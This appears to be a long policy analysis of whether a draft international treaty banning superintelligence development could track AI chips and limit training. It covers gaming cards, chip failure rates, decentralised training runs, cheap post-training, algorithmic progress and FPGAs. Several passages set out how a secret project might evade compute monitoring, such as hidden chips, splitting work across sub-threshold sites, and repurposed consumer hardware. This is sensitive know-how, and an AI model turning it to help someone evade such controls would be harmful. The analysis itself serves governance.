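An inventory with an error of 1% would be an excellent piece of accounting in most industries. One per cent of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the largest AI data centre in the world, xAI's Colossus 1, contained in February 2025 according to Epoch AI. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each chip:

- 200,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes

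If the hardware within that error were assembled in one cluster, it could reach the draft treaty's limit for a prohibited training run within hours. Most of the error would consist of double-counted orders, mistaken prices and misclassified chips rather than hardware that could train a model. But the records would look the same if somebody had hidden 200,000 chips.

Estimates of the world's AI chip stock can be wrong by this much even when nobody hides anything. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A treaty body with serial numbers could avoid this mistake, but it would have to reconcile records from many countries for chips sold before anyone planned to track them. To rule out a secret cluster of 384 H100-equivalents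 from records alone, it would have to keep its error below 0.002% of the 2025 stock.

### Gaming cards and other consumer devices

The totals above exclude consumer GPUs. Nvidia's graphics processors for games work in much the same way as its data-centre chips, and researchers often use them for small AI projects. How much consumer GPUs would add to the totals depends on how many of them equal one H100, and estimates of that ratio differ widely.

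MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. One of MIRI's staff has guessed 3 to 300 times for most laptops. By that guess, a billion laptops would equal between 3.3 million and 333 million H100s. The high figure would far exceed the capacity of every data centre on Earth, while the low one is comparable to the chips held by small cloud companies.

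Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different machines by different measures. At the draft's 16-bit precision, the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, performs about 165 trillion operations per second in the mode normally used for training. That is a sixth of the H100's 989 trillion. A mid-range card such as the RTX 4060 performs around 30 trillion, about one thirty-third of the H100's speed. Typical laptops have no separate graphics card and usually perform fewer than 10 trillion. MIRI's ratio of 3 to 10 is therefore about right for expensive gaming cards but too low for most of what people own, and ordinary laptops fall toward the upper end of the 3 to 300 range.

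A recent gaming card such as the RTX 5080 roughly matches an H100 in the 32-bit arithmetic used for graphics, because most of the H100's advantage comes from circuits specialized for AI calculations. The H100 has five times as much memory, 80 gigabytes against 16. Memory is often the tighter constraint in training, since a model too large for one card has to be split among several, which then spend time exchanging data.

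The following table uses 16-bit precision throughout. The device counts and average speeds are round figures, accurate to within a factor of two or three.

| Device | Approximate number | Share of one H100 | Nominal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards sold 2022–2026 | 175 million | 3–5% | 5–9 million |
| Games consoles of the current generation | 110 million | 2% | 2 million |
| Laptops in use | 1 billion | 0.3–1% | 3–10 million |
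| Smartphones in use | 4–5 billion | 0.1% or less | up to 5 million |

The first row assumes sales of about 35 million desktop cards a year. Even if each card is somewhat faster than assumed, the world's gaming cards have far less combined capacity than its data-centre chips. A few years ago they had more. Since the data-centre stock doubles in less than a year, gaming cards' share of the total will keep falling, though their absolute capacity will not.

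The totals for consoles, laptops and phones overstate usable computing power even more. Console makers lock their machines to approved software. Laptops and phones have slow links, share their small memories with the device's other tasks, and slow down when they get hot. Matching 16 H100s would take about 100 RTX 4090s or 500 mid-range cards, but thousands of laptops or well over ten thousand phones. Someone could plausibly put that many graphics cards in a warehouse. The main worry about laptops is political, because a definition of "AI chip" loose enough to include them would put a billion people under the treaty.

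A set of gaming cards would reach the draft's memory limit before its speed limit. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 54 of them exceed the 1,280 gigabytes at which a set of AI chips becomes a covered cluster, though their combined speed equals that of only nine H100s. The memory limit would apply to gaming cards only if the treaty body decides that they count as AI chips, which the draft leaves open.

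### Could somebody collect gaming cards on a large scale?

The total number of gaming cards matters less than the number one organisation could collect. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), simulates a Chinese effort to stockpile as many high-end cards as possible by 2035, in three scenarios. China can't legally import the best data-centre chips but can still buy most gaming cards.

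In the baseline scenario the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids buying so many that the United States tightens its rules. In the *massive investment* scenario it spends far more and keeps its access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, since the United States would react, and treats it as an upper bound. Under *improved enforcement* the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and must rely partly on smuggling.

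The stockpile comes to hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better policy and enforcement could reduce it by a factor of about three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. They lose some of that advantage in practice, since IAPS estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. At the 2025 ratio, a million cards would do the work of roughly 330,000 data-centre chips.

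Gaming cards would probably give China at most a fifth of the computing capacity it could get from its own chip factories over the same period. IAPS therefore expects interest in the cards to depend on how well those factories do. If inspectors controlled data-centre chips and chip factories under a superintelligence ban, a secret project would lose those better options and might accept the inconvenience of gaming cards.

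The practical obstacles to using gaming cards in data centres look manageable with enough engineering. The cards are bulky and have large fans, so they fit badly in server racks, and the licence for Nvidia's consumer drivers forbids data-centre use. According to news reports that IAPS cites, Chinese workshops already rebuild cards into more suitable shapes and add memory. Chinese buyers have had good reason to find substitutes, and buyers in other countries would have the same reason once a ban made data-centre chips scarce.

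### How quickly do chips fail?

If nobody could buy new hardware, the existing stock would eventually wear out, but it is hard to say how soon. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years and notes that the exact figure is controversial. Its sales totals don't subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while sales are growing so fast but would matter a great deal once sales stopped.

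The three-to-six-year range also mixes chips that fail with working chips that companies retire because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired half of them the next year to make room for H100s. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes no retirements, because demand for older chips remains strong. Hourly rental prices for chips rose about 30% in the early months of the year. Under a ban, companies would have no newer chips to buy, and so no commercial reason to retire working ones.

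Retired chips may also be resold. A cloud company that replaces its A100s could sell them to a university, a small business or someone who doesn't want to be registered. Each resale makes the manufacturer's records less useful. A buyback scheme would cost money but could remove these chips sooner than wear would.

Published failure data come mostly from machines under heavy load. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. It attributed about 250 of them to the GPUs, including their memory, which is roughly 10 faults a year for every 100 chips. Engineers can clear many such faults by resetting or restarting the chip, so the rate of permanent failure must be lower, but Meta did not say by how much. The chips were also new, and electronics often have higher failure rates in their first months and late in life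 than in the years between.

A longer record exists for Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee operated for almost seven years. Its engineers had to rework the GPUs on a large scale three times and later found that reliability depended heavily on how well the machine removed heat. Owners can control heat, so someone who runs chips below full power in a cool room should lose fewer of them than a company that keeps every chip busy day and night. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody has published a comparable failure record for lightly used AI chips.

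Repair keeps a stock of machines in use for longer than any single machine lasts. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs, along with fans, power supplies and circuit boards that can fail separately, so a technician can often build one working server from two broken ones. Blackwell chips may be harder to keep running, since Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72 with shared cooling and cables. An owner without access to the manufacturer's parts would depend on spares bought in advance or taken from broken racks.

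The end of driver support would do even less to force old chips out of use. A computer operates its GPU through programs called drivers, which manufacturers eventually stop updating. Version 13 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, came out in August 2025 without support for the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Owners can keep using their V100s with the older software, and a computer that never goes online has little need for security updates. But they lose access to tools that require the newer version, so a project that wants to follow the latest methods has to adapt them to the older software itself. IAPS recommends withholding support and warranties from gaming cards used in data centres, but only to discourage that use.

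### What would remain after sales stopped

Suppose that all sales of AI chips ended on 31 December 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures up to 2025 and the extrapolation for 2026, manufacturers would have sold 0.3 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024, 14 million in 2025 and 33 million in 2026. About 60% of the stock would be less than a year old.

Two of the three curves below assume that chips become more likely to fail as they age. The share still working at age *a* is 0.5 raised to the power (*a*/*m*)³, where *m* is the age by which half have failed. With *m* = 4.5 years, about 80% survive for three years and 20% for six, which matches Epoch AI's typical lifespan. The curve with *m* = 10 years represents chips that are used carefully and repaired. The third curve removes 10% of the remaining chips every year, as if every fault in Meta's cluster had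 been permanent and age made no difference.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half gone after 4.5 years | 53 million | 43 million | 11 million | 5,000 |
| 10% lost every year | 49 million | 39 million | 29 million | 17 million |
| Half gone after 10 years | 54 million | 53 million | 46 million | 21 million |

For the first two years the assumptions hardly matter, because most of the chips are new. At least 39 million H100-equivalents would remain at the end of 2028, about twice the stock at the end of 2025. By 2036 the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000. The lowest estimate, 5,000 H100-equivalents, comes from the far tail of a formula and deserves little trust, particularly since the lifespan it assumes reflects when companies replace chips as well as when chips break.

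A hidden cluster of 10,000 new H100s would wear out on the same curves. If half the chips fail by the age of 4.5, the cluster would take about 7.5 years to fall below the 384 chips that can finish a prohibited run in a month. It would take about 17 years if half fail by the age of ten, and about 31 years if 10% fail every year. A government that relied on attrition could therefore be wrong by decades about when the cluster would fall below that size.

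There is almost no direct evidence of how many AI chips survive ten years of use. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in late 2022, so no H100 will be ten years old before 2032. Older supercomputers used simpler chips, and laboratories usually dismantled the machines within ten years to make room for faster ones. Predictions about a chip's eighth or ninth year of use, when its owner has every reason to keep it running, are mostly guesswork.

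A treaty would begin to fill this gap as a by-product of its inspections. Inspectors would have to certify the destruction of every broken chip, so the treaty's register would gradually become a record of when millions of chips failed. But the record would cover only chips at monitored sites, which are probably used more heavily than hidden ones, and the first ten-year results would arrive after most of the decisions that depend on them had been made.

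## How much AI could be trained or run on uncontrolled hardware?

People can already run capable AI models on hardware that no government monitors, and a small cluster is enough to train such models further. Training a leading model from scratch is much harder, and nobody has done it on scattered machines. The largest known training run over the internet used about half as much computing as the draft treaty would prohibit, and it ran on data-centre chips. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so hardware that is harmless today may become dangerous.

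### What each activity requires

Pre-training, or training from scratch, starts with random parameters and feeds the model huge amounts of text, often trillions of tokens. Post-training starts from a pre-trained model and usually needs far less data. Inference, or running a model, uses the parameters to produce text or other output without changing them.

| Activity | Computing | Memory per parameter | Traffic between devices |
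|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 6 FLOP per parameter per token, often over trillions of tokens | About 16 bytes | Heavy throughout |
| Post-training | The same rate, usually over far fewer tokens | About 16 bytes, or less if only a small part of the model changes | Heavy, but lighter for some methods |
| Running | 2 FLOP per parameter per token | Half a byte to 2 bytes | None if the model fits on one device |

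Training a model takes more memory than running it because the device has to store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages that steady the corrections, as well as the parameter itself. As a rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming card, while training it in the usual way takes about 512 gigabytes, or more than twenty 24-gigabyte cards.

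### Why scattered devices are worth less than their total

The world's desktop graphics cards have a combined theoretical capacity equal to that of several million H100s. Their small memories, slow connections and frequent failures prevent them from all working on one model at full speed.

At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 1.5 billion parameters during training, and an H100 can hold one of about 5 billion. A model suited to a 10²⁴ FLOP run has about 90 billion parameters and needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Sixty RTX 4090s could just hold it, with no room left for the data they are processing. Engineers can move some of what the GPUs hold into the computer's ordinary memory, but this slows training.

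When a model or its training data is spread over several chips, the chips have to keep exchanging results. According to Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, each chip usually analyses a batch of data, makes a small improvement to the model and shares it with the other chips. This happens several times a second, until the chips have made billions of updates.

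Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare connection speeds. Chips inside a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in a data centre exchange tens. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, thousands of times less than the links inside a server. If a model has 8.6 billion parameters and the correction to each takes 2 bytes, a full exchange of corrections moves roughly 34 gigabytes through every participant's connection. That takes about 15 minutes at 300 megabits per second, while a data centre finishes a whole training step in less than a second.

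Failures are also a bigger problem outside a data centre. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest one, and a single failure stops the run. Even on Meta's own hardware, the Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours. In the 40-day run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, or one change every 45 minutes. Standard software would have gone back to the last saved copy of the model after each departure and made little progress.

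Researchers have found ways around much of this. Participants can work alone for longer between exchanges, share only compressed summaries of their changes, and carry on when one drops out. In tests with smaller models of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines. Results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange.

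### The largest runs over the internet

The table lists four projects that trained language models over the internet. The FLOP totals assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants and hardware | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in all | 32.7% on MMLU |
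| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time, each expected to have 8 or more B200s | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Close to a centralised reference run |

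The details of Covenant-72B and the MMLU scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built Covenant-72B themselves and compared it with other models. They tested an early, unfinished version of Consilience, so its poor score may be weak evidence about the method.

Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs, produced a model about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as many tokens. The Covenant model scored slightly higher on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Slow connections wasted little of the project's computing time. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were working 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, was about 82%.

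Little of this involved home computers, however. Eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so each participant in Covenant-72B would have owned a covered cluster under the draft treaty. The 17 or so participants active at any time had a combined capacity of roughly 340 H100s. INTELLECT-1 also used data-centre chips, with eight at each site.

Pluralis Research split its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages of about 1.2 billion parameters each, so that no participant had to hold the whole model. The training run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster, even though machines joined and left throughout the day. But the run was small: its reported speed of 170,000 tokens per second implies that the pooled hardware had a peak capacity of about 41 H100s. At 63% efficiency, it did the work of roughly 26 H100s in one data centre.

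The two 2026 reports also allow a check on the assumption of 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic:

- Covenant-72B: a participant's eight B200s processed 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Divided by 20 H100-equivalents, that is 2 × 10¹⁴.
- Pluralis-8B: 170,000 tokens per second comes to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Divided by 41 H100-equivalents, that is also about 2 × 10¹⁴.

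Both projects achieved about a fifth of the rate that the draft's calculation assumes. At that rate, a prohibited run on 384 H100-equivalents would take five months instead of one. Communicating over the internet explains only part of the shortfall, since even the centralised cluster in the Pluralis comparison would have reached only about a third of the assumed rate. A skilled team working in a single building could do better than either project, so the draft's assumption is reasonable as a worst case.

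All these runs used far less computing than those of the leading companies. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80 times as much as Covenant-72B, and outside estimates for the biggest runs of 2025 exceed 10²⁶. But Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. At that pace, a run over the internet would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in the second half of 2026. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Pluralis-8B, the more recent run on consumer cards, was far smaller than either.

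### Could many small sites add up to a large one?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that pool hardware over the internet. The companies' approach matters little here because the sites would still be too large to overlook. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it could let them divide a 10-gigawatt run among ten sites of about a gigawatt each.

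Community projects are also easy to find, in their case because they operate in public. Covenant-72B recruited participants through a public blockchain, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard. A ban would make recruitment at this scale a crime, and most volunteers would presumably leave.

A single organisation with many small clusters would be harder to deal with. Each of INTELLECT-1's sites had eight H100s, half the number that may stay unmonitored. The draft treaty would treat all 14 sites as one covered cluster because the chips worked on the same job, but an inspector who visited only one site would find nothing unlawful. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, and says a developer could do the same with chips rented from several cloud companies. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to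 detect the largest training runs by physical means within a decade. Ansari's survey gave 10 billion parameters as the size reached by internet training, although Covenant-72B had reached 72 billion a month earlier.

The draft's memory limit is meant to prevent this. In Covenant-72B, every participant had to store a full copy of the model, so a cap on memory also caps model size. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes hold about 80 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 90 billion of a well-proportioned 10²⁴ FLOP run. The cap is less effective against the Pluralis method, in which each machine held only a seventh of the model. Splitting a 72-billion-parameter model into pieces of the same size would require about 60 stages, and every batch of data would have to cross the internet between consecutive stages. Nobody has shown that this works at such a scale.

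*The Closing Window* (2026) also proposes a maximum memory for unmonitored clusters. If that were not enough, governments could monitor smaller clusters, which would make tracking more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade detection. The draft treaty would ban research on decentralised training, but the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are already public, so the ban could stop only further improvements.

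### Starting from a model that is already public

A secret project would have little reason to train a model from scratch when it could download a stronger one for free. Dozens of participants with expensive chips trained Covenant-72B, and its chat version scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. EXAONE 4.0, a model from the South Korean company LG with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 82% in figures collected by Epoch AI, and anyone could download it by mid-2025. The test conditions differed, but not enough to explain a gap of this size.

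Post-training builds on such models, and it can be cheap. Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chat assistant with a further 14.8 billion tokens:

- 6 × 72 billion × 14.8 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 1% of the computing used in the original training and is below the treaty's reporting threshold. Under the draft's assumptions, a lawful cluster of 16 H100s could do it in five days, or in a little over three weeks at the speed Covenant's participants achieved. The full post-training allowance of 10²³ FLOP would cover about 230 billion tokens for a model of this size.

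Small amounts of post-training can also change what a model can do. In early 2025, a group led from Stanford University trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from China, on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. In scores that Epoch AI collected, the original model correctly answered 47% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the modified one about 60%. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the group was passing on an existing ability more than creating a new one.

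Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, suits scattered hardware better than pre-training because most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate machines can run with little communication. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used this approach over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

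How far this could go is unclear. A treaty could plausibly prevent modifications that need thousands of chips, but for smaller ones it would depend mostly on owners obeying its limit.

### Running models on a gaming card

Running a finished model is the easiest of the three activities, because a model that fits on one device avoids the problems of scattered hardware. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500.

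The comparison ends in August 2025, and these were among its strongest entries:

| Test | Model that fits on one gaming card | Earlier leading model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, a combination of several tests | Qwen3 30B, July 2025: 53 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024: 52 |
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 74% | OpenAI's o1, December 2024: 75% |
| LMArena, where users choose between two answers | Qwen3 30B, July 2025: 1,382 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 1,367 |

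GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025, scored 69 on the combined index. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier finding that open models of any size trail the frontier by 5 to 22 months. If the gap has stayed the same since, a gaming card in late 2026 can run models comparable to the best of late 2025 or early 2026.

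Developers did not train these models on gaming cards, though. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 series on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the draft's limit. A ban would therefore cut off better small models as well as better large ones, but those already released would remain.

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run much larger models. Its 1,280 gigabytes of memory are enough for a trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, about the size of Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of 2025.

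*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that when a model runs on a home computer, outside any network service, authorities have no shared system to monitor. Their only fallback is to control the hardware. Many small installations might together have as much computing power as one large AI service without any of them being conspicuous. Since machines don't need to be connected to run separate copies of a model, the total capacity of scattered hardware is a better guide to how many copies people could run than to what they could train.

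The draft treaty mostly accepts this, because it bans creating new models but allows people to run old ones. That is safe only while no released model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own research, but models have improved considerably in the more than a year since. If somebody released a model that could do such research, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would need much more invasive controls on use.

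### How better algorithms shrink the task

Algorithmic gains come from better model designs, data and training procedures, and they apply to old chips as well as new ones. If the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a run that takes time *T* today will take *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

Sixteen H100s need about two years (730 days) to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run. The next table shows how long the same chips would need to produce an equally capable model later.

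| Years from now | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 243 days | 122 days | 46 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days | 4 hours |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a run that is impractical today would take less than three months if it started two years from now. If *g* = 3, governments would have to lower the monitoring threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years to keep the present margin of safety. Some hobbyists own eleven RTX 4090s, which together have the capacity of two H100s.

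A single RTX 4090 would need around 190 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At *g* = 3, algorithmic progress would take about five years to cut the time for an equivalent training run to one year. It would take about three years at *g* = 6, or two at *g* = 16. Memory would probably become the tighter limit before then, unless better algorithms also made the models much smaller.

The estimates of *g* differ so much partly because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues take the factor of 3 from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and measured how well models predict text. That measure leaves out most of the gains from post-training, which became much more important after 2023. Placing the results of many benchmarks on a common scale captures some of those gains and gives a factor of about 6.

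The highest figures come from *catch-up progress*, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an existing ability falls. One way to measure it is to track the least computing anyone had used to reach each score on a combined benchmark index. From 2023 to 2025, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year across the scores, and by a weighted average of nearly 60.

These figures are uncertain. Estimates for individual scores range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, and some are based on only two record-setting models. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to running. A plausible range for the coming year is still a factor of 2 to 200.

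Catch-up progress is also an imperfect guide to the danger from a secret project. It is fast partly because later developers can train on the output of stronger models and already know the goal is achievable. A project trying to build something more capable than any existing model would have neither advantage. The high figures are more relevant to a project trying to reproduce a company's best unreleased or restricted model, which may itself be dangerous.

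### Would a ban on research slow this down?

The draft treaty restricts AI research to slow this progress. If the historical factor of 3 per year continued, Scher and colleagues write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider it morally undesirable to try.

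Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* inspired the draft, make a similar concession in the book's online supplement. They would allow individuals to own about eight unmonitored H100s. But they say the period in which AI requires enormous computing power "won't last forever", because even if all large-scale training stopped, people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works and use it to invent more efficient algorithms.

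A research ban would probably slow progress considerably. Researchers usually test new methods in many experiments, some of them large, and a ban on big training runs would remove much of the hardware they use for these experiments. Without new leading models, developers would eventually run out of things to copy from existing ones. The research community is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most would probably obey the law, and those who did not could no longer publish openly or build on each other's results.

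Suppose a ban reduced *g* from 3 to 1.3. The two-year run on 16 H100s would still take 432 days after two years, and would drop to 81 days only after more than eight years. No one has tried to suppress research in a field this large and well known, so 1.3 is only an illustration.

An average rate may also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A few people with common hardware could come up with a comparable idea, and inspectors might get no warning. Entirely different approaches to AI might need far fewer chips.

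Claims of this kind deserve some scepticism until they are shown to work at scale. In 2019 Chen and colleagues at Rice University trained one type of network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than on a V100, then one of Nvidia's best data-centre chips. They calculated only the parts of the network likely to matter for each input. If the method had worked for AI in general, controls on GPUs would have been nearly pointless. But developers did not adopt it widely and still train large models on GPUs and similar chips.

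### Algorithms against attrition

Hidden chips could become more dangerous over time, because algorithms would probably improve faster than the chips wear out. At *g* = 3, the computing needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, while half of a stock of chips might take 4.5 to 10 years to fail. Attrition could offset such progress only if two-thirds of the remaining chips failed every year.

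At these two rates, a hidden cluster that lost half its chips within 4.5 years could then do the equivalent of 70 times as much training as when it was new, because each remaining chip would accomplish 140 times as much. The cluster's useful capacity would peak after about seven years, at 160 times the original level. After ten years almost all the chips would have failed, but the few that remained would still have about 30 times the original cluster's useful capacity.

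If 10% of chips are lost each year, useful capacity falls only if *g* stays below 1.11. For wear alone to reduce the danger from hidden hardware, a research ban would therefore have to hold algorithmic progress below about 11% a year. The lowest of the three estimates implies 200%.

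## Could programmable chips (FPGAs) stand in for controlled AI chips?

A secret project that could not get AI chips might turn to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are powerful and common in telecoms equipment, radar and medical scanners. FPGAs run trained language models fairly well but are much worse at training, since one of the best FPGA cards does 16-bit arithmetic at about 1/190 the speed of an H100.

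### What an FPGA is

Most chips leave the factory with fixed circuits, but an FPGA contains a large grid of general parts, and the buyer decides how they connect. The V80, a high-end card from the American company AMD, has 2.6 million lookup tables. Each is a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of a few input bits, so it can act as any small logic circuit. The grid also contains 10,848 *DSP slices*, which are hard-wired units that multiply and add, and about 84 megabytes of memory. Wires and electronic switches connect all these parts.

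A configuration file, or *bitstream*, sets the tables and switches. An engineer describes the desired circuit in code, and the manufacturer's software works out which parts to use and how to connect them. Loading a new file is quick. *FlexLLM* (2026) uses one circuit to read a prompt and another to write the answer, and the card switches between them in about 0.3 seconds.

An FPGA's function can therefore change long after its sale. Some developers now release models in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format from 2023. Older GPUs have to convert these numbers before multiplying them. In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an existing FPGA card circuits for the format by loading a new bitstream.

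### Why a firmware mandate fits badly

A manufacturer can give an FPGA a secret key and secure boot, like those on an H100. Many FPGAs can already refuse configuration files that lack a valid signature, but the buyer usually creates the signing key, because the feature exists to protect the buyer's design.

An attestation report could include a measurement of the configuration file loaded onto an FPGA, but the verifier would have nothing to compare it with, because each customer writes its own configuration and may change it often. Nvidia, by contrast, writes the firmware for every H100. An unfamiliar FPGA measurement could come from a secret AI project or from an update to a mobile-phone mast.

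A regulator could ask customers to submit their designs for review. Amazon, which rents out FPGAs, already checks customers' designs before loading them. Reviewers would look for large arrays of multipliers, but radar and mobile networks need those too.

Counting FLOP would also be unreliable. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces much of a model's arithmetic with lookups in tables of precomputed answers, which cuts the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of four. A meter on the DSP slices would miss much of the work done by lookup.

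Petrie's licence, which counts clock cycles, would suit FPGAs better because it limits running time regardless of what the circuit does. But a late renewal could then shut down a phone network or a hospital scanner.

### One FPGA card against one H100

The table compares the V80 with the H100. The V80's memory and price come from AMD. Its power comes from He and colleagues, as do its arithmetic rates at the 250 megahertz their design reached. The H100's specifications come from Nvidia, with arithmetic rates halved to remove the speedup from skipping zeros, and its price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

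| | AMD V80 | Nvidia H100 | H100 ÷ V80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 5.3 trillion | 989 trillion | 187 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 25 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 79 |
| Memory bandwidth | 820 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4.1 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 |
| Maximum power | 190 W | 700 W | 3.7 |
| Price | $9,495 | $25,000–32,000 | 2.6–3.4 |

The V80's 16-bit rate follows almost directly from its design. Each DSP slice can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle:

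- 10,848 × 2 × 250 million ≈ 5.4 trillion operations per second

Per dollar, the V80 has about three-quarters of the H100's memory bandwidth but only about one-sixtieth of its 16-bit arithmetic, so the card is useful for running models but poor at training them.

A chip generating one token for one user reads each parameter from memory and performs two operations with it. At 16 bits per parameter, that is one operation per byte. The V80 can do 6.5 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 can do about 295, so both spend most of their time waiting for memory, and most of the H100's extra computing capacity goes unused.

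The balance changes when a chip uses each parameter for many tokens at once. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), serving 32 users of Llama 3 405B together takes about 42 operations per byte. That is more than the V80 can handle, but the H100 can handle it easily. Training processes far more tokens in each step, so arithmetic usually becomes the limit.

### Language models on FPGAs

The table shows four recent designs. Yang and colleagues report the figures for EdgeLLM, a 2025 design, alongside their own. The largest system, from *CD-LLM* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combines one V80 with eight older U250 cards.

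| Design | Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruella | 1 U55C | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37 | 1.8 joules |
| EdgeLLM | 1 VCU128 | ChatGLM2, 6 billion | 53 | 1.1 joules |
| FlexLLM | 1 U280 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 144 | up to 1.6 joules |
| CD-LLM | 1 V80 and 8 U250s | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 2,722 for 256 simultaneous requests | up to 0.7 joules |

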